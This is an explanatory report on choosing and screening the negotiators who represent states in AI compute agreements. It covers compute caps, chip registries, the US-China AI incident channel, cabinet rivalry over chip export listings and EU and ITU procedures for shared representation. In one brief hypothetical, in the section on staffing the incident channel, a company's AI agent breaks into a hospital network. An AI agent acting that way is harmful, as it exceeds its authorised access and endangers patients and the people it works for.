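# Choosing who negotiates for a state in international agreements on AI compute, and handling their conflicts of interest

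## What is being negotiated and what a conflict of interest is

Much of the bargaining between states over artificial intelligence concerns compute, meaning the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI systems, and the processing power they supply. The people who understand compute best have often worked for chip designers, cloud companies or AI laboratories, and some still own shares in them or hope to go back. So a government has to find a negotiator who can follow the technical arguments, and has to make sure that this person bargains for the country. States have faced the same difficulty in talks on radio, satellites and shipping, but it is worse with compute because so few firms produce it.

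### Why states bargain over chips

Chips are physical objects, whereas algorithms and training data are easy to copy and hard to find. The usual case for regulating chips, given in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), is that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Outsiders can spot large training runs because they need buildings that draw a lot of power. Governments can withhold advanced chips through export controls and licences. Engineers can count the arithmetic used to train a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which gives a rough measure of how capable the model will be.

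Compute use is hard to verify in practice. Inspectors cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation with a power meter alone. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on companies' own compute figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

The small number of suppliers is the stronger argument. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. Those firms are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The relevant chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. They also go out of date within years or even months, so a country cannot stockpile them and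 then stop relying on the sellers.

But when chipmaking is concentrated in a handful of firms, a few companies also stand to gain or lose from an agreement's wording. Belfield estimated that the largest training run feasible by 2030 would need tens of millions of chips, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment, so a small change of wording can affect a lot of money. For example, the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise that threshold to 10²⁶. By Ansari's figures, frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, so a tenfold increase equals about twenty months of growth. A company whose next model would fall between the two thresholds has a strong interest in who negotiates the number.

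Belfield gives a precedent from the 1990s, when US drug companies lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

### Four kinds of agreement

The most ambitious kind is a cap on training compute, under which no party may train a model with more than a set amount of computation. No such agreement exists. So far there are only written proposals, including the "pause button" proposal described below and a draft agreement on superintelligence. In April 2026, Ansari placed the international compute proposals at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, published just before the two countries' summit of November 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable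 future".

States already make chip export or access deals, in which one state lets another buy chips or use computing power, usually on conditions. One example is the arrangement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates, which The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) calls the AI Acceleration Partnership. American limits on sales to China are not such a deal, because Washington imposes them alone. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the best chip China may buy under licence is the H200, a second-tier product of the US designer Nvidia, and that the Commerce Department tightened the rules again in mid-November, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

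Supply-chain coalitions are also growing fast. In the US-led Pax Silica, governments cooperate on the minerals, energy, factories and chips that AI depends on. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). In November, ten countries, including India and the United States, signed a further declaration on securing AI supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

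An incident-notification channel lets one government warn or question another when an AI system does something dangerous. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up, but how much they agreed is unclear. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, told the news agency AFP that the real questions were who would staff each end and whether the text defines an "incident" at all, which could mean a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash. AI companies have a stake in that definition because it could determine which of their failures a foreign government hears about. This report therefore covers such channels, although they are not strictly compute agreements because they neither limit nor move chips.

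### Two proposals for limiting compute

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts what nuclear material can be exported to states that have not accepted international safeguards. A new International AI Agency would help write safeguards for AI development and monitor compliance. Members would refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips to any state that had not met the safeguards. A state that met them later could regain access.

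He would build this up in four phases:

1. Every advanced chip gets a unique identifier, and producers and sellers report each transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. A chain of custody makes the last recorded holder answerable for a missing chip, and inspectors audit at random from the factory to the data centre.
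3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips themselves. One would time a chip's reply to a coded signal, since a chip that someone has moved to another continent takes longer to answer.
4. Members withhold chips from states that stay outside the agency.

Belfield argues that states would join partly to keep their own access and partly because none wants a "compute haven" to undercut its rules the way a tax haven does. He also gives objections to the scheme. It rewards smuggling and domestic chip industries, and it denies some countries a technology that others are allowed to have, which the Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent. China could also see it as another hostile act. Belfield replies that the 2024 export controls cut off all of China's access to advanced chips, whereas the agreement would at least offer a way to regain it.

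That reply is weaker now. By late 2026 Washington was licensing the H200, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, spoke of "a paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers as their country builds its own chips. He added that China was probably many years behind, which may well be true, though an official defending the policy would be expected to say it. Even so, withholding chips puts little pressure on buyers who order few of them.

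The other proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), goes further. It calls for a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a threshold before they begin. The paper distinguishes FLOP from FLOPS. FLOP is the total number of calculations in a training run, and regulatory proposals often mention 10²⁵ as a first ceiling. FLOPS is the number of calculations a cluster of chips can do per second, for which the figure is often 10²⁰. A cluster of that size running at full speed would reach the 10²⁵ ceiling in about 28 hours.

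Their tools fall into three groups. Technical ones sit in the hardware, such as a tamper-proof counter that halts a chip at its limit. Traceability tools follow chips and customers through the supply chain. Regulatory ones include export controls and production quotas. The proposal also separates writing a rule, enforcing it and verifying afterwards that people obeyed, and compares these to a tax code, the tax an employer withholds from wages, and an audit. Because better algorithms let developers do more with less compute, a fixed ceiling goes stale, so an expert panel would meet regularly to revise it. (Who appoints the panel, and who pays its members the rest of the year, is exactly the kind of question that a conflict-of-interest rule has to answer.)

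The hardware is the weak point. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and development, and cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If the work started now, a treaty could not rely on them before about 2032. States that signed a cap sooner would have to use cruder evidence, much of it from billing records and other data that the companies hold. The negotiators would then depend on information from the firms whose conduct they were limiting.

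### Who speaks, and what they sign

The state is the principal, the party on whose behalf others act, though in practice the government decides what the state wants. The representative is the person or body the state names to speak for it. A lead negotiator heads the delegation, which is everyone the state officially sends. Advisers supply knowledge of subjects such as chip design or export law, but they cannot commit the state to anything. Observers attend without becoming parties to the result. Taiwan, for example, joined sessions at the first Pax Silica summit but did not sign.

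These titles are a poor guide to influence. A lead negotiator who doesn't know what an on-chip meter costs will probably use an adviser's figure, and that figure is worth checking if the adviser's firm would have to build the meter. A rule that covers only the lead negotiator would miss the adviser's conflict of interest.

A delegation may negotiate a treaty or a political commitment. A treaty binds its parties under international law, while a political commitment is a written understanding without that force. The verbs often show which one a text is. Treaties use "shall", whereas the Pax Silica declaration, in the copy that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs provides, uses "we intend to" and "we seek to". The US-China channel also rests on soft wording. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's own account of what the leaders agreed. According to the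 White House, a "Super Intelligence" dialogue will meet by November; according to the Chinese State Council, an "AI" dialogue will meet in November.

Some understandings are looser still. After the November summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this, so outsiders must rely mostly on a participant's recollection.

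Conflicts of interest matter even when a text is not binding. Many constitutions require a legislature to approve treaties, and somebody there may ask who drafted a clause and why. Political commitments are often made without that approval, so guarding against conflicts of interest depends more on who is chosen to represent the state.

### Five kinds of conflict

A conflict of interest is a private interest or a second duty that could influence how a representative does the job, whether or not it has done so. In talks on compute, it can arise in at least five ways.

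Shareholdings are the most familiar conflict of interest. If a lead negotiator owns Nvidia stock and is negotiating whether a country may buy the H200 or a better chip, a deal that allows more advanced chips could raise the value of the negotiator's shares. A spouse's shares create the same conflict, and a broad index fund creates a weaker one because Nvidia is only one of hundreds of companies in it.

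A conflict of interest can also come from a current employer or client. For example, an engineer on leave from a cloud company might advise the delegation on how large a data centre must be before its owner has to report it. The US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set the threshold for clusters at 10²⁰ operations per second together with a minimum networking speed. The engineer would know whether the employer's clusters exceed such a threshold, and would owe loyalty to both the employer and the state.

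A conflict of interest is harder to see when it comes from a job the official hopes to get, because there may be no contract and no money. For example, an official negotiating whether chips must carry location checks might hope to work for a chip designer in two years. Even without a job offer, the official may give the industry's objections a little more weight than they deserve.

An institution can have a conflict of interest even when its officials have no private stake. For example, a ministry that owns a national data-centre company and leads the talks on inspecting data centres is helping to write rules that would apply to its own company. Recusal, where an individual stays out of the matter, does not help much because the replacement comes from the same ministry.

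The last kind is payment or pressure from a foreign state. For example, a consultant might take fees from a government that wants a larger chip quota. A foreign state can also put pressure on a negotiator through a romantic relationship or a secret, neither of which would appear on a form that asks only about shares.

### Where a conflict begins and ends

Ethics rules commonly distinguish actual, potential and apparent conflicts. An official who owns shares in a chip designer has an actual conflict if she is negotiating chip exports, even if she has behaved impeccably so far. If she works on fisheries but might move to the chip talks next year, the conflict is potential, and her government still has time to deal with it easily. If she sold the shares months ago but an old public register still lists them, the conflict is only apparent. An apparent conflict can still do damage, because the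 other delegations and her own parliament cannot see her brokerage account and may discount what she tells them.

These are conflicts of interest, not corruption. A conflict of interest is a situation a person is in, often through no fault of their own, so a government can act on it before the talks open without accusing anyone of anything. Corruption is an act, such as taking money for a concession, and an investigator has to prove it after the event.

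Ordinary policy bias, such as a belief that chip exports should be freer or that AI development should stop, is not in itself a conflict of interest, however strong it is. Bessent had voiced differences with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, over how tightly to restrict AI chips, and later played them down. That appears to be a policy dispute of the kind cabinets exist to settle, and a president may deliberately pick a negotiator who leans one way. The distinction is less clear when someone is paid to promote a belief. The pause-button proposal has a co-author who works for PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. If a state took on such a person as an adviser, their opinion would be no reason to exclude them, but they should disclose the job, just as they should disclose a job at Nvidia.

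## Choosing the office or person who leads the talks

Before a government can check a negotiator for conflicts of interest, it has to choose which office the negotiator will come from. A trade official and an intelligence official would probably negotiate different agreements on compute, even if neither owned shares in a chip company, because they know different things and answer to different people.

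### What each office knows and what it may give up

Governments usually choose from six candidates. The tendencies described here come from each office's daily work, and a strong minister can counteract them.

Diplomats in a foreign ministry know the other government and how to write a text that many states can sign. Few of them could judge whether 10²⁵ FLOP is a sensible compute ceiling, so they rely on advisers for the numbers. They answer to a foreign minister whose job is to maintain good relations, and they may give up precision to get an agreement. For example, states will agree more readily to a channel for "serious incidents" if the text leaves the term undefined. A foreign minister can sign a treaty without full powers, the document that authorises most other negotiators. But the ministry doesn't license chips or run data centres, so before it can make any promises it needs promises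 from the offices that do, and getting them can take months.

A finance or trade ministry has more to bargain with, such as lower tariffs or easier investment, and its officials often know their counterparts from earlier rounds. It answers to the head of government and hears constantly from exporters and banks. It can commit quickly on anything within its own powers. The risk is that AI safety becomes one item on a long list, and the ministry trades it for something with a clear monetary value. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave a speech on 10 November 2026 that covered an AI alert channel, tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of American farm products. He was handling all three at once, though nothing suggests that he traded one for another.

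Technology ministry officials are the most likely to know what an on-chip meter can do. They also know the companies they subsidise, license or promote, so they may give up limits that would reduce a national champion's sales. Technology ministers tend to rank below finance and foreign ministers, and can rarely promise more than the licences and budgets they control. The United States has no technology ministry. The closest equivalent for chips is the Commerce Department, which grants export licences and also helps American firms sell abroad.

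A security official, such as a national security adviser or an intelligence chief, sees reports on smuggling, cyberattacks and military uses of AI that other negotiators get late or not at all. This official also answers almost directly to the leader and can act within hours in a crisis. But a security official is likely to give up verification in the talks. Inspectors who count chips in a data centre may learn what the military runs there, which gives the official a reason to refuse inspections at home. The other side will then refuse them too, and without inspections a cap on training compute would be nearly worthless.

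The leader's personal envoy can negotiate fastest, because the envoy can phone the leader for an answer between sessions. An envoy also knows what the leader wants, which may be more useful than knowing about chips. But an envoy answers to one person and often has to deliver something before a summit, so they may neglect the details. The ministries that have to carry out the deal may never have agreed to it, and the promise may not hold once the envoy loses the leader's favour.

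A legislature can also create a negotiator by law. Congress did this with the US Trade Representative, whose office negotiates trade agreements full time and reports to both the president and Congress. The law also bars some people who have advised foreign interests from holding the post. The office keeps its staff and files from one deal to the next. Legislators are less likely to reject an agreement if the negotiator consulted them early, but consulting them makes the office slow to commit. Its staff are used to trading market access, so they may undervalue commitments that don't open markets, such as a promise to report AI incidents.

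### How AI joined the US-China trade talks

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping put AI on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the first round would take place before Xi's visit to Washington. It would be the first such dialogue under the Trump administration.

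Economic officials led both delegations when the United States and China met on 20 September. Bessent, of the US Treasury, met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also took part, according to The Straits Times' *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that the Americans had kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not initially said whether it accepted the proposal. The officials also worked on starting up a new Board of Trade, which is meant to settle the tariff cuts, according to Mueller's *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (2026).

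Five days later the White House announced the channel and the dialogue. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but analysts thought the new working groups were useful because they could keep disputes from escalating.

In November the dialogue moved to Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on the 19th. Bessent and He had planned to discuss safety protocols, the emergency channel and standards for testing advanced models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The presidents were due to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit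 in Miami.

Using the economic channel made some things easier. Bessent and He already had a working relationship and a reason to keep meeting, so nobody had to build a new forum before discussing AI. Both could also take questions directly to their leaders. A vice-premier ranks above China's ministers, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes Bessent as the lead American official on relations with China. The leaders' summits gave them deadlines. They went from proposal to agreement in five days, which is very fast for two governments that distrust each other, though leaving so much out of the agreement helped.

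Keeping chips out of the talks became harder. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials would certainly raise export controls, because these are the main obstacle to China's progress in AI. It is difficult to tell an economic counterpart that you won't discuss the economic question he cares about most. Bessent had also spent months pushing for tighter chip restrictions, and got them hours before he left for Asia. Remler took this as a signal that Bessent wanted cooperation on AI risks but would not compromise national security to get it. Chinese officials could just as easily have taken it as a reason to withhold cooperation on safety until Washington eased the chip controls.

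The economic channel also put finance officials in charge of subjects outside their field. Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, for example, but defence officials in both countries would have to decide what counts as a major military operation. He also had little room to bargain, because Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails.

China's vice-premier negotiates, but its foreign ministry publishes the account of the talks, so it is hard to know what Beijing has accepted. Bessent expected the two governments to compare methods for testing models before release and for keeping people in charge of consequential decisions. China's public summary listed neither subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

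### Who will answer the incident channel

EconoTimes reported that by 17 November neither government had publicly named anyone to staff the channel or explained what either side should do after an alert. It cited an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Christopher LaRoche, who compared the plan with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He argued that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

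The office that negotiates a warning channel does not have to run it. Suppose an AI agent from an American company breaks into a Chinese hospital network at three in the morning, Washington time. Treasury officials could have written the rule that requires a warning, but they would need the company to explain what the agent was doing and a cyber or intelligence agency to assess whether that explanation was credible. An official who has to make four calls before sending an alert will probably send it late. It would make sense to choose the channel's staff before defining an incident, because the staff will know which definitions they can apply within an hour. They also need screening for conflicts of interest, since a duty officer with ties to the company could otherwise be deciding whether to report its failure to a foreign government.

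### "Commerce has the pen"

Treasury Secretary Bessent led the talks with China, but he did not control chip exports. The Commerce Department keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that need extra licences to receive American goods. A committee led by Commerce, with members from State, Defense and Energy, decides which companies to add, and it consults Treasury when appropriate, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*.

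The quarrel was about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that had reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips. US authorities suspected it of diverting some of them to China, but Megaspeed said there was no evidence of that. Unnamed sources told Curi and Caputo that White House and intelligence officials had been pressing Lutnick, the commerce secretary, since autumn 2025 to act. By the same account, Bessent asked him in the White House Situation Room on 5 November why the firm was still not on the list, and Lutnick said he would look into it. A Commerce spokesperson said no such conversation took place.

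On 13 November Bessent said on CNBC that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had all favoured listing Megaspeed for months, but "Commerce has the pen". Boston 25 News' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports* (2026) called this an unusually public rebuke of a fellow cabinet member. Asked about the split three days later, Trump said there were two views on how to handle China and neither was right or wrong. He conceded that Lutnick "might have delayed" the listing, but said the aim was to avoid a blow-up with Beijing. He also ruled out replacing Lutnick, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*.

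Also on 16 November, Commerce issued its rule on overseas data centres. Data centres with customers in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their end users before they can get the chips, and sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences. The rule carried Commerce's name, but Mint reported that Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. So the administration got its decision by moving the drafting out of Commerce, but it did not settle who would make the next decision.

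The most obvious harm from the split was delay. Curi and Caputo found that Commerce had not added any companies to the Entity List in more than a year. Another was that Beijing could see the disagreement. Television coverage showed which secretary took the harder line, and both travelled to Asia with Trump, so a Chinese official who wanted a softer answer could easily have approached the other secretary.

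The split also made it harder to tell a policy dispute from a conflict of interest. Trump gave an ordinary policy reason for the delay, but Boston 25 News mentions Lutnick's reportedly close relationship with Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. The New York Times reported that a Commerce under-secretary had stopped an investigation into Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened, though a person familiar with the investigation denied that Nvidia had intervened. If one office had held written instructions on chips, an outsider could at least have asked whether Commerce followed them. Instead, Congress has to reconstruct events afterwards. According to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, both Democrats, demanded that Lutnick preserve his records on Nvidia exports, and he reportedly agreed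 to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December.

The split looks more like a failure to decide than a tactic, because the disagreement held up a decision that four other agencies wanted. There is still a case that it did little harm, or was even useful. The Los Angeles Times describes Bessent as an enforcer who took a tougher line than Trump himself wanted to take with Xi, and negotiators have long paired a friendly negotiator with a stern one, though this works only if the two agree in private on what they will accept. The two secretaries were also personal rivals who had both wanted the Treasury job, which an organisation chart can't fix.

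A clear lead would have ended the argument between Bessent and Lutnick, though they would still have disagreed. Trump could have put the talks and the licensing decisions under one official, or told Commerce in writing to follow Treasury's position during the talks. In other governments too, the lead negotiator should either control what the state is promising or have authority over the office that does.

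### Jay Clayton's task force

On 4 October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". The press called him the new AI czar, an informal title that the venture capitalist David Sacks had held before him. Clayton's published duties are domestic, but a foreign government could easily assume from the title that he negotiates on AI. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force coordinates federal work on AI and consults companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026), it has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the role of the federal government. The report would be due at the start of February 2027.

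None of these duties involves negotiating with other states. The members Fortune names come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, not from Treasury, State or Commerce. Bessent was still leading the China talks six weeks after the appointment. The only hint of a wider role came earlier, in July, when Clayton spoke of playing a "helpful" part in economic strategy towards China while the Senate was considering him for the intelligence post (Quaggin, 2026, *Trump intel pick to play ‘helpful’ role in agreeing economic strategy*).

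If Trump did choose him to lead the talks, Clayton would bring a lawyer's training as well as the strengths and weaknesses of a security official. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and later the board of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, but he has no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He has also said that "the risk of not being first is high". That is a legitimate policy view, but someone who holds it would be an odd choice to negotiate a cap on training compute.

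The choice is less clear for the incident channel. Intelligence agencies staff desks around the clock and are used to judging uncertain reports quickly, so Clayton's staff could reasonably run the American end. But Chinese officials might hesitate to tell the head of American intelligence about a failure in one of their best models.

### Signs that the choice is failing

Whichever office leads, a government should worry when its ministers describe its position differently, or when a counterpart refused by one ministry gets a better answer from another. Ministers sometimes contradict each other on purpose. To check whether they are doing so, whoever leads the talks can privately ask each minister to write down the least the state should accept. If the answers match, the disagreement is probably staged.

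| Who leads | When it suits | Signs that it is failing | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | A treaty among many states, such as a compute cap | Key terms stay undefined from draft to draft; other ministries say they never saw the text | Technical advisers comment on every draft |
| Finance or trade ministry | A chip access deal tied to tariffs or investment | AI safety slips to the next meeting whenever trade gets difficult; the counterpart turns every AI session to chips | A deputy who handles only AI, with a separate agenda |
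| Technology ministry | Chip registries and technical standards | Its positions track one company's; more senior ministries reopen points it had agreed | A lead from outside the ministry, with its engineers as advisers |
| Security official | Incident channels and military uses of AI | It demands inspections abroad and refuses them at home; legislators cannot find out what it promised | A civilian deputy and a public summary of each round |
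| Leader's personal envoy | Breaking a deadlock before a summit | Leader and envoy describe the deal differently; ministries do not carry it out | A ministry takes over once the leaders agree in principle |
| Negotiator created by statute | A binding deal that the legislature must approve | The counterpart goes over its head to the leader; consultations outlast the deadline | The leader says publicly that this office speaks for the state |
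| No clear lead | Hardly ever | Ministers rebuke each other in public; counterparts shop between ministries; one office holds up what the rest want | A written decision on who leads and who can overrule whom |

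## One representative for several states

A lead negotiator can represent several governments. States with few specialists share a representative because a ministry with two chip experts cannot send them to every meeting on registries, inspections and export licences. Some small states let a company speak for them instead. States also share a representative to gain bargaining power. A country that buys 1 per cent of the world's advanced chips has little influence alone, but sellers would not want to lose a group of 27 such countries. European Union law can also require member states to share a representative, because they have given the Union the sole power to make treaties on certain subjects.

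### How the EU negotiates

Article 218 of the *Treaty on the functioning of the European Union* divides the work mainly between the European Commission and the Council of the European Union. The Commission, the EU's executive, usually negotiates. The Council, in which a minister from each of the 27 member states votes, authorises the talks, instructs the negotiator and approves the agreement.

The closest example is the Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that commits its parties to keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It comes from the Council of Europe, which is not part of the EU but a separate organisation of 46 states, including all 27 EU members. The convention does not limit compute, but it is the first binding international treaty on AI, and the EU took it through every step of Article 218:

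1. The Commission recommends talks. It did so on 18 August 2022, in the European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022).
2. The Council authorises the talks and issues negotiating directives, which serve as the negotiator's mandate. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022) followed on 21 November.
3. A special committee of member-state officials follows the talks. The Council gave this job to its working party on telecommunications, and the Commission had to consult it and report to it regularly. The negotiators approved the convention's text in March 2024, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024).
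4. The Council authorises the signature, as it did on 28 August 2024. Věra Jourová, a Commission vice-president, represented the EU when it signed in Vilnius a week later, according to the EEAS's *The European Commission signs historic Council of Europe Framework Convention* (2024).
5. The European Parliament gives its consent. It did so in a resolution of 11 March 2026, the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The European Parliament recorded 455 votes in favour, 101 against and 74 abstentions.
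6. The Council concludes the agreement, which is the EU's final approval. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) did this on 21 April, and the EU ratified the convention on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

Trade agreements follow the same procedure, but Article 207, in the part of the treaty on *The Union's External Action*, also requires the Commission to report regularly to the Parliament during the talks. A chip access deal that changed tariffs would probably fall under this rule.

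The convention is not yet in force. It will take effect about three months after it receives five ratifications, at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three. As long as the 27 EU states have no seats of their own, those three must come from the Council's other 19 members. The shared seat is probably not the main cause of the delay, because 15 of those 19 have signed and none has ratified. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) points out that a government improves its reputation just by signing, whereas ratifying can require a parliamentary vote and new laws.

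### What the member states could still say

The Council authorised the Commission to negotiate only on matters of exclusive competence, where the Union alone may act. Member states stayed in the talks. A compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) made clear that they could speak in support of the Union's position. They could not easily speak against it, because EU law obliges them to cooperate sincerely with the Union's negotiator.

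National security was the hardest subject. The draft offered the governments two options. Under Option A, security would remain each state's responsibility, and the decision would acknowledge that the talks covered some national powers. Under Option B, the governments would instruct the Commission to keep security out of the convention. The final decision kept Option A's wording. In a statement attached to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), the Commission objected that the limit to the EU's exclusive competence was legally incorrect and that the whole convention might fall within that competence anyway.

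The Commission had won most of this argument by the time of signature. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2024/2218* (2024), the governments accepted that the EU had exclusive competence and that only the EU should become a party. Twenty-four voted in favour and three abstained, according to the Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2024). The convention excludes national security activities but still expects states to conduct them in line with international law. Portugal put its disagreement on record, arguing that this part involved powers the states share with the Union.

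Once the convention is in force, its parties will meet regularly to interpret it and consider amendments. Each EU state may send one person to these meetings as part of the Union's delegation. The Council has told the Commission not to discuss national security there, and the member states have no seats of their own from which to discuss it. If another party raises the subject, there may be nobody who can answer for the 27 countries. This gap would matter much more in a compute agreement, because the same data centre can train a civilian model one month and a military one the next.

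The Council also wants the EU to have 27 votes at these meetings. The parties have to adopt their voting rules by consensus, so any of them could block this. Some may well do so, because if all 20 other signatories joined with one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of 47 votes, enough to win any simple-majority vote alone. If the EU doesn't get 27 votes, the Council wants the Commission to propose that the member states join alongside the Union. The Commission has promised only to consider "other appropriate courses of action". France warned that if the states got neither the votes nor their own seats, it would consider the Union's interest poorly defended.

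### Sharing a position but keeping the vote

Radio conferences use a looser method. Every three or four years, the members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, meet to decide which radio frequencies satellites, phones, aircraft and other services may use. Between conferences, regional groups such as CEPT in Europe and CITEL in the Americas agree on common proposals. A state that dislikes a proposal can decline to sign it and submit its own. One person may present the proposal at the conference for the group, but every state can still send its own delegation, which often includes company engineers, and each state has one vote under the ITU's constitution. If the group's speaker gives up a frequency band that Norway needs, Norway's delegation can object in the same meeting.

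The ITU also limits how many votes one delegation can cast. A state that cannot send anyone may authorise another state's delegation to vote and sign for it, and a delegation that has to miss a meeting may authorise another to vote for it. But the ITU's convention allows a delegation to use only one proxy vote, so it can cast at most two votes, including its own. ITU's *Credentials* explained for the 2023 conference in Dubai that a delegation may receive several proxies but use only one at a time.

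A delegation holding a proxy can vote for the absent state but cannot speak for it. Suppose a small country gives its proxy to another delegation to save the cost of travel, and negotiators then rewrite a clause it cares about. The proxy holder can vote no but cannot explain the country's objection, so the country loses its chance to persuade other delegations.

The radio method protects each member better than the EU's does, but it gives the group less to bargain with. A regional group cannot promise that its members will vote for a compromise, so the other side may prefer to approach the members one at a time.

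### When one member has the chip industry

A negotiator who represents several states may favour one of them, even without owning shares or wanting a job in industry. In talks on compute, that is likely to be the state with the chip industry. Its engineers supply most of the technical advice, and the other side wants its products more than anything the other members can offer. It can also threaten to leave the group and negotiate alone. The Netherlands is in roughly this position in the EU, because it is the only EU country among the five places where the key chip suppliers are based.

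The AI convention was an easier case. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, found from interviews that the AI Act guided the EU's entire negotiating posture. The Commission had proposed the Act, so it had an institutional interest in a treaty that left the Act unchanged. That interest probably did the member states little harm, since the Act would bind all of them anyway. Many of them, including Germany and France, also preferred a treaty with many parties to a more ambitious one with few, but their interests would differ more over chips.

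Suppose three states share a negotiator in talks on a compute agreement. One makes the machines that chip factories use, another hosts large data centres, and the third does neither. The other side will accept either of two drafts. Draft 1 lets equipment be exported freely but requires strict, costly inspections of data centres and guarantees no state access to computing power. Draft 2 keeps export licences for equipment, makes inspections lighter and reserves some computing time for states without data centres. The invented figures below show what each state would gain or lose under each draft, in billions of dollars.

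| | Equipment maker | Data-centre host | State with neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | +8 | −2 | −1 | +5 |
| Draft 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |

A negotiator told to get the best deal for the group could choose Draft 1 and point to its higher total, even though it would leave two of the three states worse off than having no agreement. Outsiders could not tell from the result whether the negotiator had added up the gains honestly or had listened too much to the equipment maker's advisers.

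Draft 1 may still be the right choice. If the equipment maker paid the host 3 billion and the remaining state 2 billion, it would keep 3 billion, and the other two would gain as much as under Draft 2. The conflict of interest harms the other two states when the negotiator accepts Draft 1 without arranging those payments. The EU has a common budget that could help with such payments. A regional radio group has no comparable budget, so its members rely on keeping their votes.

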